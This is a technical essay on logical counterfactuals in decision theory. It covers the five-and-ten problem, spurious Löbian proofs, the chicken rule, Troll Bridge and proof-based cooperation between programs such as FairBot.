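Functional decision theory works only if someone has already drawn the graph that links the agent's function to the rest of the world. One alternative is to give the agent the source code of its whole world, including itself, and let it prove what follows from each choice. Vladimir Slepnev described such a design in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, where a deterministic program `world()` calls a deterministic program `agent()` and returns a utility. Nobody has to tell the agent where its own program runs because, as Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a formal proof of what happens if the program returns *a* will identify the agent however the world contains it.

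Agents of this kind can fail at a problem that has no predictor in it. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its universe as two programs, here in slightly simplified form:

```
def A():
    search all proofs up to some large limit for a proof of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        with x and y taken from {0, 5, 10}
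    if the search finds one with x > y:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10

def U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

The agent receives whichever it takes, the five or the ten. It looks for a proof that the five is worth more than the ten, and takes the ten if it finds none. Since the five is worth less, we would expect the search to fail.

Each program mentions the other, and the agent also reasons about its own text. A technique called quining makes this possible without the text having to contain itself. A program stores a template of its own text with a gap in it, plus an instruction to fill the gap with a quotation of the template. Carrying out the instruction produces the complete text. One template can generate both programs this way, so each has access to the full source of both.

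### The proof that the agent takes five dollars

Let *P* be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0". The second half looks plainly wrong, because anyone can see that U pays 10 for a 10. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves *P*.
2. The agent's search then turns up a proof of the kind it is looking for, with *x* = 5 and *y* = 0. Since 5 is more than 0, A returns 5.
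3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of *P* true. The second half is true as well, because A does not return 10, and in formal logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever follows the "then".
4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. This reasoning uses nothing except the text of the two programs, so PA can carry it out too, which gives $\mathrm{PA} \vdash (\square P \rightarrow P)$.
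5. By Löb's theorem, $\mathrm{PA} \vdash P$.
6. The supposition in step 1 is therefore correct. The agent finds a proof and takes the five dollars.

PA has proved nothing false here. It also proves the sentence we wanted, "if A returns 10 then U returns 10", directly from the text of U. The two conditionals about returning 10 are compatible, and together they imply only that A does not return 10.

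Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the ten because it can prove that the ten pays nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects the ten. The broader term, spurious counterfactual, covers any claim about an action's result that holds only because the agent does not take that action. The arrow in the agent's search was supposed to mean "what would happen if", but the arrow of formal logic has a much weaker meaning.

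### Search limits, search order and proof length

Step 2 holds only if the agent's limit on proof length is high enough. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but this agent stops searching at its limit. If the limit is low, the agent finds no spurious proof and takes the ten, but only because the ten is its default. If the limit is high enough, a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length applies, and the agent always takes the five.

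Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated" by having the agent take the five if it finds a particular proof and the ten otherwise. An agent that treated the two actions more evenly would look for any proof of what they yield, then take the action with the higher payoff in that proof. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten in this universe, because the true payoffs follow from a few lines of code.

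That success is fragile. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) considers a universe that performs a long, complicated computation before it pays out the ten. A genuine proof about the ten must now include that computation, which makes it much longer. The spurious proof stays about as short as before, because it relies only on the agent never taking the ten. If the long branch paid 0 instead of 10, the same agent might take the five because of the spurious proof, and its choice would happen to be correct.

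The post also shows that valid proofs can lead an agent to a bad action even if it checks them carefully. Its agent receives a proof from a separate program, verifies it, and acts on it if it is valid. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The program searches for a proof of the sentence "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it does not it gets at most 5". If a proof exists, the program finds it, the agent accepts it and takes action 1, and the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem a proof does exist, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5.

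The agent's knowledge of its own search order matters too. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) analyses an agent with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that immediately determines whether a given sentence has a proof. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is Wei Dai's proposal that an agent pick the policy with the highest expected utility, supposing that its own algorithm follows that policy.) For each action, the agent searches a list of possible payoffs in order and records the first that PA proves would follow. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, PA also proves every conditional about what that action would yield, so the agent records the first payoff on the list; otherwise it records the true payoff.

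Suppose the list for the ten begins with 0 and the list for the five begins with 5. If PA proved that the agent does not take the ten, the agent would record 0 for the ten. It would record 5 for the five either way, because 5 is both the first entry on that list and the true payoff. It would therefore take the five. So PA proves that if it is provable that the agent does not take the ten, then the agent does not take the ten. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take the ten, and the agent takes the five. If both lists begin with 10, the argument fails, because a proof that the agent does not take the ten would lead it to record 10 for the ten. The two cases differ only in the order in which the agent considers the payoffs.

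### Why more thought or a little doubt does not help

The agent cannot correct its choice by checking its work, as it could with an arithmetic error, because every line of its proof is valid and the conclusion is true. A longer search only makes the agent more likely to find the proof. Experience cannot correct the choice either, because the agent never takes the ten and so never observes the payoff from taking it.

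Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty about its situation may not free an agent from the circle, in reply to the common suggestion that a realistic agent would always have enough uncertainty to break it. They say an agent that is 95 per cent confident of being in a five-and-ten problem can go through the usual proof within that 95 per cent. Suppose it expects to get 10 dollars for the ten in the remaining 5 per cent of cases. This adds only 50 cents to the value of the ten, while the five is worth at least 4.75 dollars.

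Doubt about hardware removes the 0/0 problem but does not make the agent's expectations sensible, as the cosmic-ray example in the first section showed. Soares and Fallenstein add a variant in which the agent takes the best action only when a cosmic ray strikes. Supposing that it takes that action, it would pay a significant sum to be reset. They conclude that a conditional probability can be well defined and still reflect an action's possible causes rather than its consequences.

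### Taking any action that one has proved one will not take

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that stops the spurious proof before it can start. In his words, the agent should "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Others call this playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), whose basic idea he credits to Nesov and himself, builds it into an agent that works with a formal system *S* such as PA:

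1. If *S* proves that the agent does not take some action *a*, take *a*.
2. Otherwise, for each action *a*, find a utility *u* such that *S* proves "if the agent takes *a*, the universe returns *u*".
3. Take the action with the highest utility found.

If *S* is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the agent can never prove in advance what it will do. *S* cannot prove that the agent won't take the ten, because the agent would then take the ten at once and *S* would have proved a falsehood. It also cannot prove that the agent *will* take the ten, because it would then also prove that the agent won't take the five, and the first rule would make the agent take the five.

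This removes the premise that Löb's theorem needs, which is that a proof of "if A returns 10 then U returns 0" would make that sentence true. Suppose again that *S* proves the sentence. *S* also proves "if A returns 10 then U returns 10" from the text of U, so it proves that A does not return 10. Under the first rule, the agent then takes the ten and receives 10 dollars, which makes the sentence false.

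Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's program. *S* can prove from the text of the universe alone that one-boxing yields 1,000,000 dollars and two-boxing 1,000. If *S* also proved that one-boxing yields 42, it would prove that the agent does not one-box, and the agent would then one-box. Only the correct payoffs are provable, so the agent takes one box. The same argument makes it cooperate with an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who trusts *S* can use this reasoning to predict the agent's choice, but the agent can't, because *S* cannot prove its own soundness. The agent's uncertainty about its own policy comes from its first rule rather than a shortage of time, since an oracle gives it unlimited proofs.

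Without an oracle, a programmer has to decide how far the agent should search. Slepnev objects that a fixed limit is "a magic constant in the code" that nothing in the problem determines. *a model of udt without proof limits* suggests basing the limit on the difficulty of the problem. The agent first finds a proof about each action and notes the length *L* of the longest. It then searches for proofs that it will not take an action, up to a much larger length such as $10^L$.

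Soares and Fallenstein get a similar effect with no explicit rule. Their agent considers possible outcomes from best to worst, and takes the first action it finds that provably leads to the outcome under consideration. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it finds no proof that either action yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, that action would provably lead to the best outcome on the list, because a false premise implies anything. The agent would then take that action or another that provably leads to the best outcome. Such proofs are therefore harmless, because they exist only when the agent really does get the best outcome.

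Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent of his kind is safe in all cases only if its list of payoffs for every action begins with the best possible payoff, which amounts to playing chicken. If the list for any action begins with a lower payoff, there are payoffs for which the agent passes over the best action.

The method still has awkward features. Benson-Tilsen remarks that the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule from its source code if it could. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. The obvious translation is to take any action that has probability 0. In one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, however, this rule may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, a number greater than 0 but smaller than every positive fraction.

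Soares and Fallenstein add that the method works only when the agent reasons about itself. Suppose the same procedure evaluates a program that always returns "Low", in a world where High pays 3, Med 2 and Low 1. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that Med would lead to a payoff of 3. If the procedure happens to consider Med before High, it names Med as the best choice. When the procedure evaluates itself, the way it would respond to such a proof prevents the proof from existing, but a program that always returns "Low" has no such response. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what such a program should have chosen, or whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. But the example suggests that the chicken rule only keeps one particular agent from meeting the cases where logical implication gives the wrong answer about hypotheticals.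 The next section describes a bridge guarded by a troll, where the rule fails even for an agent that follows it.

Another idea is to keep logical implication and filter out the spurious cases by proof length. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested that a conditional is "silly" if its shortest proof works by disproving its first half. Slepnev answered that he could defeat any such test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* later argued against a related proposal by Garrabrant.

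### Acting at random now and then

Learning agents usually find out what an action does by trying it. Under epsilon-exploration, an agent takes each action with at least some small probability, so if it plays enough games like five-and-ten, it will eventually take the ten and observe the reward. This works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might conclude that what it learns while exploring doesn't apply when it isn't exploring. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making the agent switch to another action whenever it becomes too confident of what it will do. This is similar to the chicken rule, except that near-certainty triggers the switch instead of a proof.

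Exploration shows an agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an explorer who applies for a job as a security guard in a world full of explorers. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. If the guard steals only as a rare random act, the interviewer may be unable to foresee it, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. The guard keeps the job and the stolen goods, and learns that stealing is profitable. But a guard who stole routinely would look untrustworthy at the interview.

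The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent normally takes one box but sometimes departs from this at random, and these departures don't occur in the predictor's run of the agent. When the agent takes both boxes at random, the predictor has still predicted one-boxing, so the agent gets $1,001,000. It learns that two-boxing is better, and once it starts two-boxing as a rule, the predictor leaves box B empty. Slepnev raised this problem when a reader proposed replacing agents at random as an aid to proofs. The method gives the intended answer only if all copies of the agent make their random departures together, which he thought unrealistic in cases such as the prisoner's dilemma.

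So exploration gives the five-and-ten agent the evidence it lacked about taking the ten. But that evidence is misleading when something else in the world responds to the agent's policy rather than to its individual acts.

### Doing without counterpossibles

Both repairs keep the question "what would happen if this program returned something else?" and are meant to protect the agent from bad answers. Jessica Taylor rejects the question. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is "A" and then takes action X. Later it runs A on its earlier observations and finds that A returns X. It still feels that it could have taken Y, but a world in which A returns Y on those observations is incoherent. She argues that no one has given a good account of such worlds, and that reasoning about them leads to a contradiction if carried far enough. She describes two ways to make sense of the robot's situation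 without such worlds.

The first, which she calls counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. The choice is open only in the sense that the robot doesn't yet know what it will do. While it is still deciding, it can use ordinary logical conditionals about each action to choose. Once it knows it won't take Y, every conditional about taking Y is trivially true and no longer useful.

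This describes the proof-searching agents above fairly well, and it has the same weakness. An agent that becomes sure of its action too early will find spurious conditionals, so the nonrealist probably still needs the chicken rule or something like it. Taylor also sees a problem of relativism. An onlooker with more computing power may already know what the agent will do, and the conditionals that guided the agent are then trivial for the onlooker. This makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another has chosen well. A nonrealist might use conditional probabilities instead of logical conditionals, and treat them as basic rather than defining them as ratios. The agent could then have expectations about an action to which it gives probability 0, but the nonrealist still has to say which expectations are reasonable.

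Taylor came to prefer the second approach, policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken Y, its policy and therefore its source code would have been different, and it would have discovered that its code was "B" instead of "A". Nothing in this counterfactual is logically impossible. Spurious proofs also have no bearing on what Y would bring, because they establish that code A returns X, and an agent considering Y supposes that its code is not A.

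This has the odd consequence that what the robot sees when it first reads its source code depends on what it does afterwards. If it had chosen Y, its programmers would have written different code, and that difference would itself require different initial conditions, other random events or even other laws of physics. But this view does help with Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares objected to asking "what if I used a different decision function?" because the predictor ran the function the agent actually uses. If the programmers would have written different code, the predictor would have run that code instead.

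But a world that differs so much from the real one may be a poor guide to action. Suppose that an agent has faced the five-and-ten choice many times and the left-hand bill has always been the ten. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world in which its code goes right in spite of that history. The most probable such world may be a strange one in which the right-hand side pays 100, and the agent would then go right for no good reason. Taylor replies that holding the code fixed is stranger, because it means imagining that a program built to pick the best option picks the worse one. It is easier to imagine that the agent has different goals or isn't an optimiser. That seems correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the agent needs a world from which it can work out what the right-hand bill is worth, and the more plausible world might not be one. Taylor herself says that the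 theory is not yet worked out, and it has no rule for choosing among the alternative codes.

### Agents that do not know their own code

Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem because everything in it is easy except the agent's reasoning about its own action. The agent knows everything about its world and only has to choose the larger sum of money. If a method of evaluating actions fails even here, it has not captured what "if I took the ten" means. A natural objection is that the problem is an artefact of unrealistic assumptions, since no real agent has perfect knowledge of its own code and hardware, and none would look for theorems about itself before picking up a banknote. Demski and Garrabrant agree that they are not predicting that intelligent machines will get stuck by deducing their own actions. Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, is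 likewise not concerned with efficient algorithms or how people decide. He asks what the correct decision is, however much computation it takes to find.

Someone outside the problem can easily find the correct hypotheticals by reading the two programs, replacing the agent with one that returns 10, and seeing that U returns 10. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent could do something similar by proving what the universe would return for each possible policy in its place. This gives the right answers and avoids spurious proofs when the result depends only on what the agent does, but it assumes that the universe comes with a marked slot for the agent. He studies the harder method to understand agents that can recognise other copies of themselves by deduction, since the universe has no marked slots for those copies. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about decision problems in general. Whoever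 can swap one agent for another has already divided the world into the agent and everything else, "which is most of the work".

People still take the ten. Someone who knows she will take it may find the alternative absurd, thinking she would have to be blind to pick up the five, but she still sees that the five would leave her worse off. Her absurd predictions do no harm because they are about the worse option, while the formal agent makes equally absurd predictions about the better one. Demski and Garrabrant do not know what keeps people from making the agent's mistake.

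## Troll Bridge: an agent punished for acting on bad reasoning

The chicken rule keeps an agent from proving in advance what it will do, which removes the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. Troll Bridge is a decision problem in which an agent that follows the rule still passes up the better action. The agent wants to cross a river and can either wade or take a bridge. A troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it if and only if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, wading is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. *Troll Bridge*, the post that tells the story in this form, credits the results to the researcher Sam Eisenstat, whose original example had no troll.

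In the formal version, the dumb reason is an inconsistency in PA, the system in which the agent looks for proofs. The agent considers the payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the payoff under consideration:

```
def U():
    if A() = cross:
        if PA is inconsistent: return -10
        else: return 10
    else: return 0

def A():
    for u in (10, 0, -10):
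        if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = u": return cross
        if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = u":  return stay
    return stay
```

These programs are mathematical definitions that no computer could run as written, because confirming that PA is consistent would mean checking infinitely many proofs. The agent has the kind of provability oracle described in the previous section. Like Soares and Fallenstein's agent, it plays chicken without an explicit rule, because a proof that it does not cross would also give it a proof that crossing yields 10.

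### The proof that the bridge will explode

The argument takes place inside PA, which can describe both programs:

1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Staying provably yields 0, so the search never gets as far as −10. The agent can therefore have crossed only because PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0.
3. PA has now proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross. It then also proves that crossing yields 10, and this is the first thing the agent checks for. PA can verify that this check succeeds, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
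4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

Unless PA is inconsistent, the agent finds no proof that crossing gives a better payoff. It finds a proof that staying off the bridge yields 0, so it wades through the stream. But if PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, a program that returned "cross" without any reasoning would get 10.

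Step 3 uses the chicken rule. An agent that has proved crossing to be disastrous can cross only if it has also proved that it won't cross. In the five-and-ten problem, acting against such a proof made the spurious sentence false, but here the troll punishes the agent for doing so, which makes the sentence true. PA could refute the sentence in the five-and-ten problem because the true payoff followed from the text of the universe, whereas in Troll Bridge the true payoff follows only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

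A proof-based agent has a fair reason to stay off the bridge, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But it is certain that crossing would cause an explosion, when it should be unsure. One reader of the post objected that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does when its search finds nothing. According to the post's reply, it would already be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action, and one can adjust the troll to match a modified agent.

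### The conjecture about short proofs

Eisenstat's original example answered a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant, co-author of *Embedded Agency*. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, Garrabrant proposed that proof length could separate real consequences from spurious ones. When the shortest proof of "if A then B" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if A then not B", he conjectured, B is what would really happen if A were true. He deliberately left the conjecture informal because nobody had a formal definition of "what would really happen".

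*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses two short programs:

```
def U():
    if A() = 2: return 5
    if PA is consistent: return 10
    return 0

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10": return 1
    return 2
```

PA proves that action 1 yields 0, by the following argument. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Its search must have found a proof that action 1 yields 10. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so PA proves that the agent takes action 1 and hence that U returns 10. But U returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and U returns 0.

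PA cannot prove that action 1 yields anything other than 0, because it cannot prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, the search would succeed trivially, and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. So the conjecture implies that the agent would really have got 0 from action 1. Anyone who thinks PA is consistent would expect 10. Eisenstat adds that even someone who distrusts this intuition should be surprised by an account of hypotheticals that gives the less plausible answer with *certainty*.

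The result holds even when both proofs exist. If the agent searches only proofs up to length *n*, PA can prove that action 1 yields 10 by running the agent to the end and showing that it takes action 2. That proof must be longer than *n*, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so the gap in length grows without limit as *n* increases.

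Eisenstat traces the error to the step from "the agent takes action 1" to "its search must have succeeded". The search causes the action, so this step infers a cause from its effect. The inference is logically valid, but people don't reason this way when they work out what would happen if the agent took action 1. Pearl's "do" operator blocks such inferences by cutting the arrows that lead into the action in a causal graph. Eisenstat's example suggests that reasoning about programs needs something similar, but nobody has a good equivalent.

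*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the conjecture by adding premises. It assumes both that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1, although the two together are contradictory. A proof that U returns 10 then takes only a few lines, while any proof to the contrary has to go through Gödel's theorem and is longer. This gives the intuitive answer for the two programs above, but according to a note at the top of the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* later built hypotheticals based on proof length into a variant of logical induction, but it has to replace probability distributions with something more general.

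### Agents that assign probabilities

An agent that acts on probabilities might do better, because it can accept a small risk that its reasoning is unsound. Probabilities remove some of the trouble that Löb's theorem causes. *Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, is a study of when agents keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle there for agents that must prove their actions good. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that agents that reason probabilistically don't face this obstacle.

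It does not help on the bridge. In the probabilistic version, the agent crosses if its probability of crossing is 0, stays if its probability of staying is 0, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility, staying if there is a tie. The first two clauses are its chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first clause. The agent also gives probability 0 to anything it can refute. If it has proved that crossing yields −10, it therefore gives probability 0 to crossing with any other result, and as long as P(cross) is above 0,

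$$P(U = -10 \mid \text{cross}) = \frac{P(\text{cross} \wedge U = -10)}{P(\text{cross})} = 1.$$

The result carries over because of this assumption. A proof about an action fixes the agent's conditional expectation for that action, even if the action is very unlikely and the agent had reason to expect something better.

Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, but it crosses anyway. Crossing cannot have looked better than staying, so the agent must have crossed because P(cross) was 0, and the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if crossing provably yields −10, it does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, so it stays and gets 0.

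This refusal is harder to justify than the proof-based agent's. Let *c* be the probability that crossing would be for the bad reason. An agent that weighed the risk would value crossing at 10 × (1 − *c*) − 10 × *c* and cross whenever *c* was below a half. If an explosion reduced utility by only 0.000001, it would cross unless *c* exceeded roughly 0.9999999. The actual agent refuses in all these cases because it has concluded that the bad outcome is certain.

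The argument as given assumes logical omniscience, but according to *Troll Bridge*, the agent only needs to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. The box in Löb's theorem must then mean "the agent's own search finds a proof", and the argument requires a version of the theorem for bounded proofs, with extra assumptions about the search. The post claims that an agent that uses a logical inductor and occasionally explores at random also fails. It may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never chooses to cross again. The post omits the derivation for this case.

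*Passing Troll Bridge* presents a modified logical inductor that seems to cross the bridge, given a suitable initial set of traders and a few further assumptions. The modification limits how much traders can bet, so the market may still disbelieve a claim after a proof of it has appeared. The existence of a proof then no longer implies that the agent believes the claim, so Löb's theorem no longer applies. The post describes the variant as "somewhat hacky".

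Forcing the agent to explore does not help either if the troll counts crossing at random as crossing for a dumb reason. *Troll Bridge* argues that exploration is closely related to the chicken rule, under which an agent does whatever it has proved it won't do. That rule can be changed in steps to doing whatever has probability 0, then to doing whatever has probability below some small ε, and finally to doing each thing at random with probability ε. An exploring agent that has proved crossing to be bad will cross only by exploring or by playing chicken. The troll punishes both, so the proof that crossing is bad still works.

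### Is the agent reasoning badly?

*Troll Bridge* compares the agent to the evidential decision theorist in the smoking lesion problem, who gives up the harmless pleasure of smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion. The agent similarly refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence of a hidden inconsistency that would cause both the crossing and the explosion. Both kinds of agent also evaluate actions in the same way, by adding an action to what they know and seeing what follows, as if they had observed themselves taking it. The post calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because the original problem is hard to set up convincingly.

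On this reading, the agent rejects crossing only because it treats crossing as evidence of its own insanity. Chess shows why this is a bad way to evaluate an option. Suppose a player sees that she can force mate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She would be foolish to conclude that the sacrifice will fail because only weak players endanger their queens and a weak player would bungle the next three moves. She has to work out where the move leads before she can tell whether it is a weak player's move.

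A reader thought that the bridge agent's reasoning sounds sane in plain words: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent, so I had better not cross. This is a reasonable defence of the proof-based agent, which acts only on proofs and so has no sane way to cross. The probabilistic agent, however, could cross as a calculated risk. Its only reason for ruling this out is its belief that only insanity could make it cross, which it holds because it has already ruled out crossing.

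Another objection is that the agent reasons as if it controlled whether arithmetic is consistent. It concludes that PA would be inconsistent if it crossed, although its action has no effect on PA's consistency. An onlooker who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to infer that PA is inconsistent, but the agent is wrong to use that inference when deciding what to do. This objection applies only to versions in which the troll tests for the inconsistency of PA. The comparison with the smoking lesion covers more cases, because it also applies when the troll reacts to the agent's playing chicken. In those versions the agent no longer seems to control arithmetic, but it still takes crossing as a sign of its own insanity.

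One can also blame the troll, since its test changes with the agent's design and a world that punishes a particular way of thinking can defeat any agent. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski answers this objection with two conditions for a genuine Troll Bridge. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its initial beliefs, and it must still seem that the agent could simply have crossed. Suppose a trial-and-error learner does no logical reasoning and the troll punishes only exploration. If the learner starts out optimistic, it crosses from the beginning and keeps being rewarded, so the first condition fails. If the troll also punishes crossings without a record of earlier successes, no agent can ever cross successfully, so refusing is no longer a mistake and the second condition fails.

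The original problem passes both tests. The troll never punishes an agent that crosses because crossing looks best, and the agent's own rules keep it from crossing for that reason. The objection that the problem is unfair is stronger when the troll punishes exploration, because trying an action to see what it does is a sensible way to learn.

### Which hypotheticals to trust

The chicken rule creates the agent's problem in *Troll Bridge*, but an agent without the rule is vulnerable to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. Benson-Tilsen had shown that his simple agents are guaranteed to take the best action in all cases only if they play chicken. The post leaves open whether to look for a full theory of logical hypotheticals or to accept that some problems are too hard.

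Eisenstat took Troll Bridge as a reason to separate an agent's hypotheticals from its conditional probabilities altogether. An agent could then expect 10 from crossing even if it had a proof that crossing yields −10, so the argument that uses Löb's theorem would fail. On this view, hypothetical beliefs are largely subjective, as prior probabilities are for many Bayesians. The main constraint is that if the agent takes an action, its expectation for that action must match what happens.

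Demski came to reject this view, and by his account Eisenstat mostly came to agree with him. Demski argues that one can build a Dutch book against any agent whose hypothetical expectations differ from its conditional ones. He also thinks a permissive agent can learn badly. In a small Newcomb problem with $1 and $10, an agent that takes one box and finds the $10 may conclude that taking both would have brought $11. Since it never sees what taking both boxes brings, it may never correct this belief.

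His own position in 2021 was that the two kinds of expectation should agree in every situation that actually arises, but that the agent should not calculate one from the other. Suppose an agent's hypothetical expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying and, for the Löbian argument, that it has proved that crossing yields −10. Its conditional expectation for crossing drops to −10, but its hypothetical expectation stays at 10. It crosses because crossing looks best, so the troll leaves it alone and it gets 10. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore not make crossing bad, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. With no such proof, the conditional expectation can also be 10. The two expectations differ only in a situation that never occurs, so a bookmaker can't exploit the difference.

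This shows that an agent could cross without being open to a Dutch book, but the example stipulates the value of 10. An agent needs a method that leads it to such values when they are right and corrects them when they are wrong, and Demski had not constructed one. His most concrete suggestion is to take expectations from the prices of conditional bets, which the market refunds if the condition turns out false, and to prevent a proof of "if I cross, the bridge explodes" from moving those prices by itself. He acknowledges that this means giving up the ratio formula for conditional probability, more radically than philosophers usually do when they want to condition on events of probability 0.

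### Weakening the agent's logic

Another way out is to give the agent a logic in which Löb's theorem does not hold. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, does this for logics of knowledge and belief, where the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" instead of "PA proves". The theorem follows from four conditions:

- the agent can consider sentences that refer to themselves;
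- if it believes "if φ then ψ" and believes φ, it believes ψ;
- it believes every theorem of the logic;
- if it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ (positive introspection).

Many standard logics meet the last three and become inconsistent once they allow self-reference. For example, a common logic of knowledge includes the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. The agent then knows "if I know φ, then φ" for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it knows every φ, including the false ones.

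Ahrenbach keeps self-reference, the truth of knowledge and the consistency of belief, but gives up positive introspection. His agents can believe something without believing that they believe it, and they don't always know whether they know something. Instead, one of his logics requires that an agent believe φ only if its beliefs are consistent with its *knowing* φ. The other requires only that the agent's knowledge be consistent with its knowing φ. He considers these agents more like people than the standard ones are, which is plausible, but they can no longer rely on an accurate view of their own minds.

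Ahrenbach does not discuss Troll Bridge, and his remedy would not work on the formal version. There, the box stands for provability in PA, and PA can verify its own proofs. The agent can't change this mathematical fact by adopting a more modest logic of belief. The remedy could matter for an agent whose choices depend on beliefs that no proof system generates. Even then, Demski's objection to loosening an agent's logic would apply. Tighter logic generally improves an agent's beliefs and makes it harder to Dutch-book, so an exception for the bridge looks unprincipled without a separate reason for it.

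Avoiding Löb's theorem may also mean losing its benefits. Andrew Critch has used a version of the theorem with bounded proofs to design programs that read each other's code and cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with one of the weaker logics would cooperate or defect there.

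## A prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other's code

In Newcomb's problem and Troll Bridge, something in the environment examines the agent. When two programs read each other's source code before a prisoner's dilemma, each agent is also the other's predictor. To predict its opponent, a program has to work out what the opponent will conclude about it, before it has made its own choice.

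Two players each submit a program to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each program receives the other's code and returns C (cooperate) or D (defect). The payoffs, taken from Soares and Fallenstein, are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets 0. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

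In the simplest cooperative equilibrium, both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both players get 2, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1. But if one copy has an extra space, both programs defect. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the researcher Caspar Oesterheld recalls a tournament held around 2014 in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained such words but defected anyway.

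A program that responds to behaviour instead of spelling would avoid this. The obvious design runs the opponent on the program's own code and copies the result:

```
def CopyBot(X):
    return X(CopyBot)
```

CopyBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. But when it plays a copy of itself, each run starts another, so none of them ever returns an answer.

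### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replace the simulation with a search for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA):

```
def FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C": return C
    else: return D
```

If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable. FairBot's behavior against itself is less obvious. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent with the code.

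Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. The argument also works when their code differs. Let *A* be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and *B* the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of *A*, and PA can verify this from the code, so $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \square A \rightarrow B$. In the same way, $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \square B \rightarrow A$.
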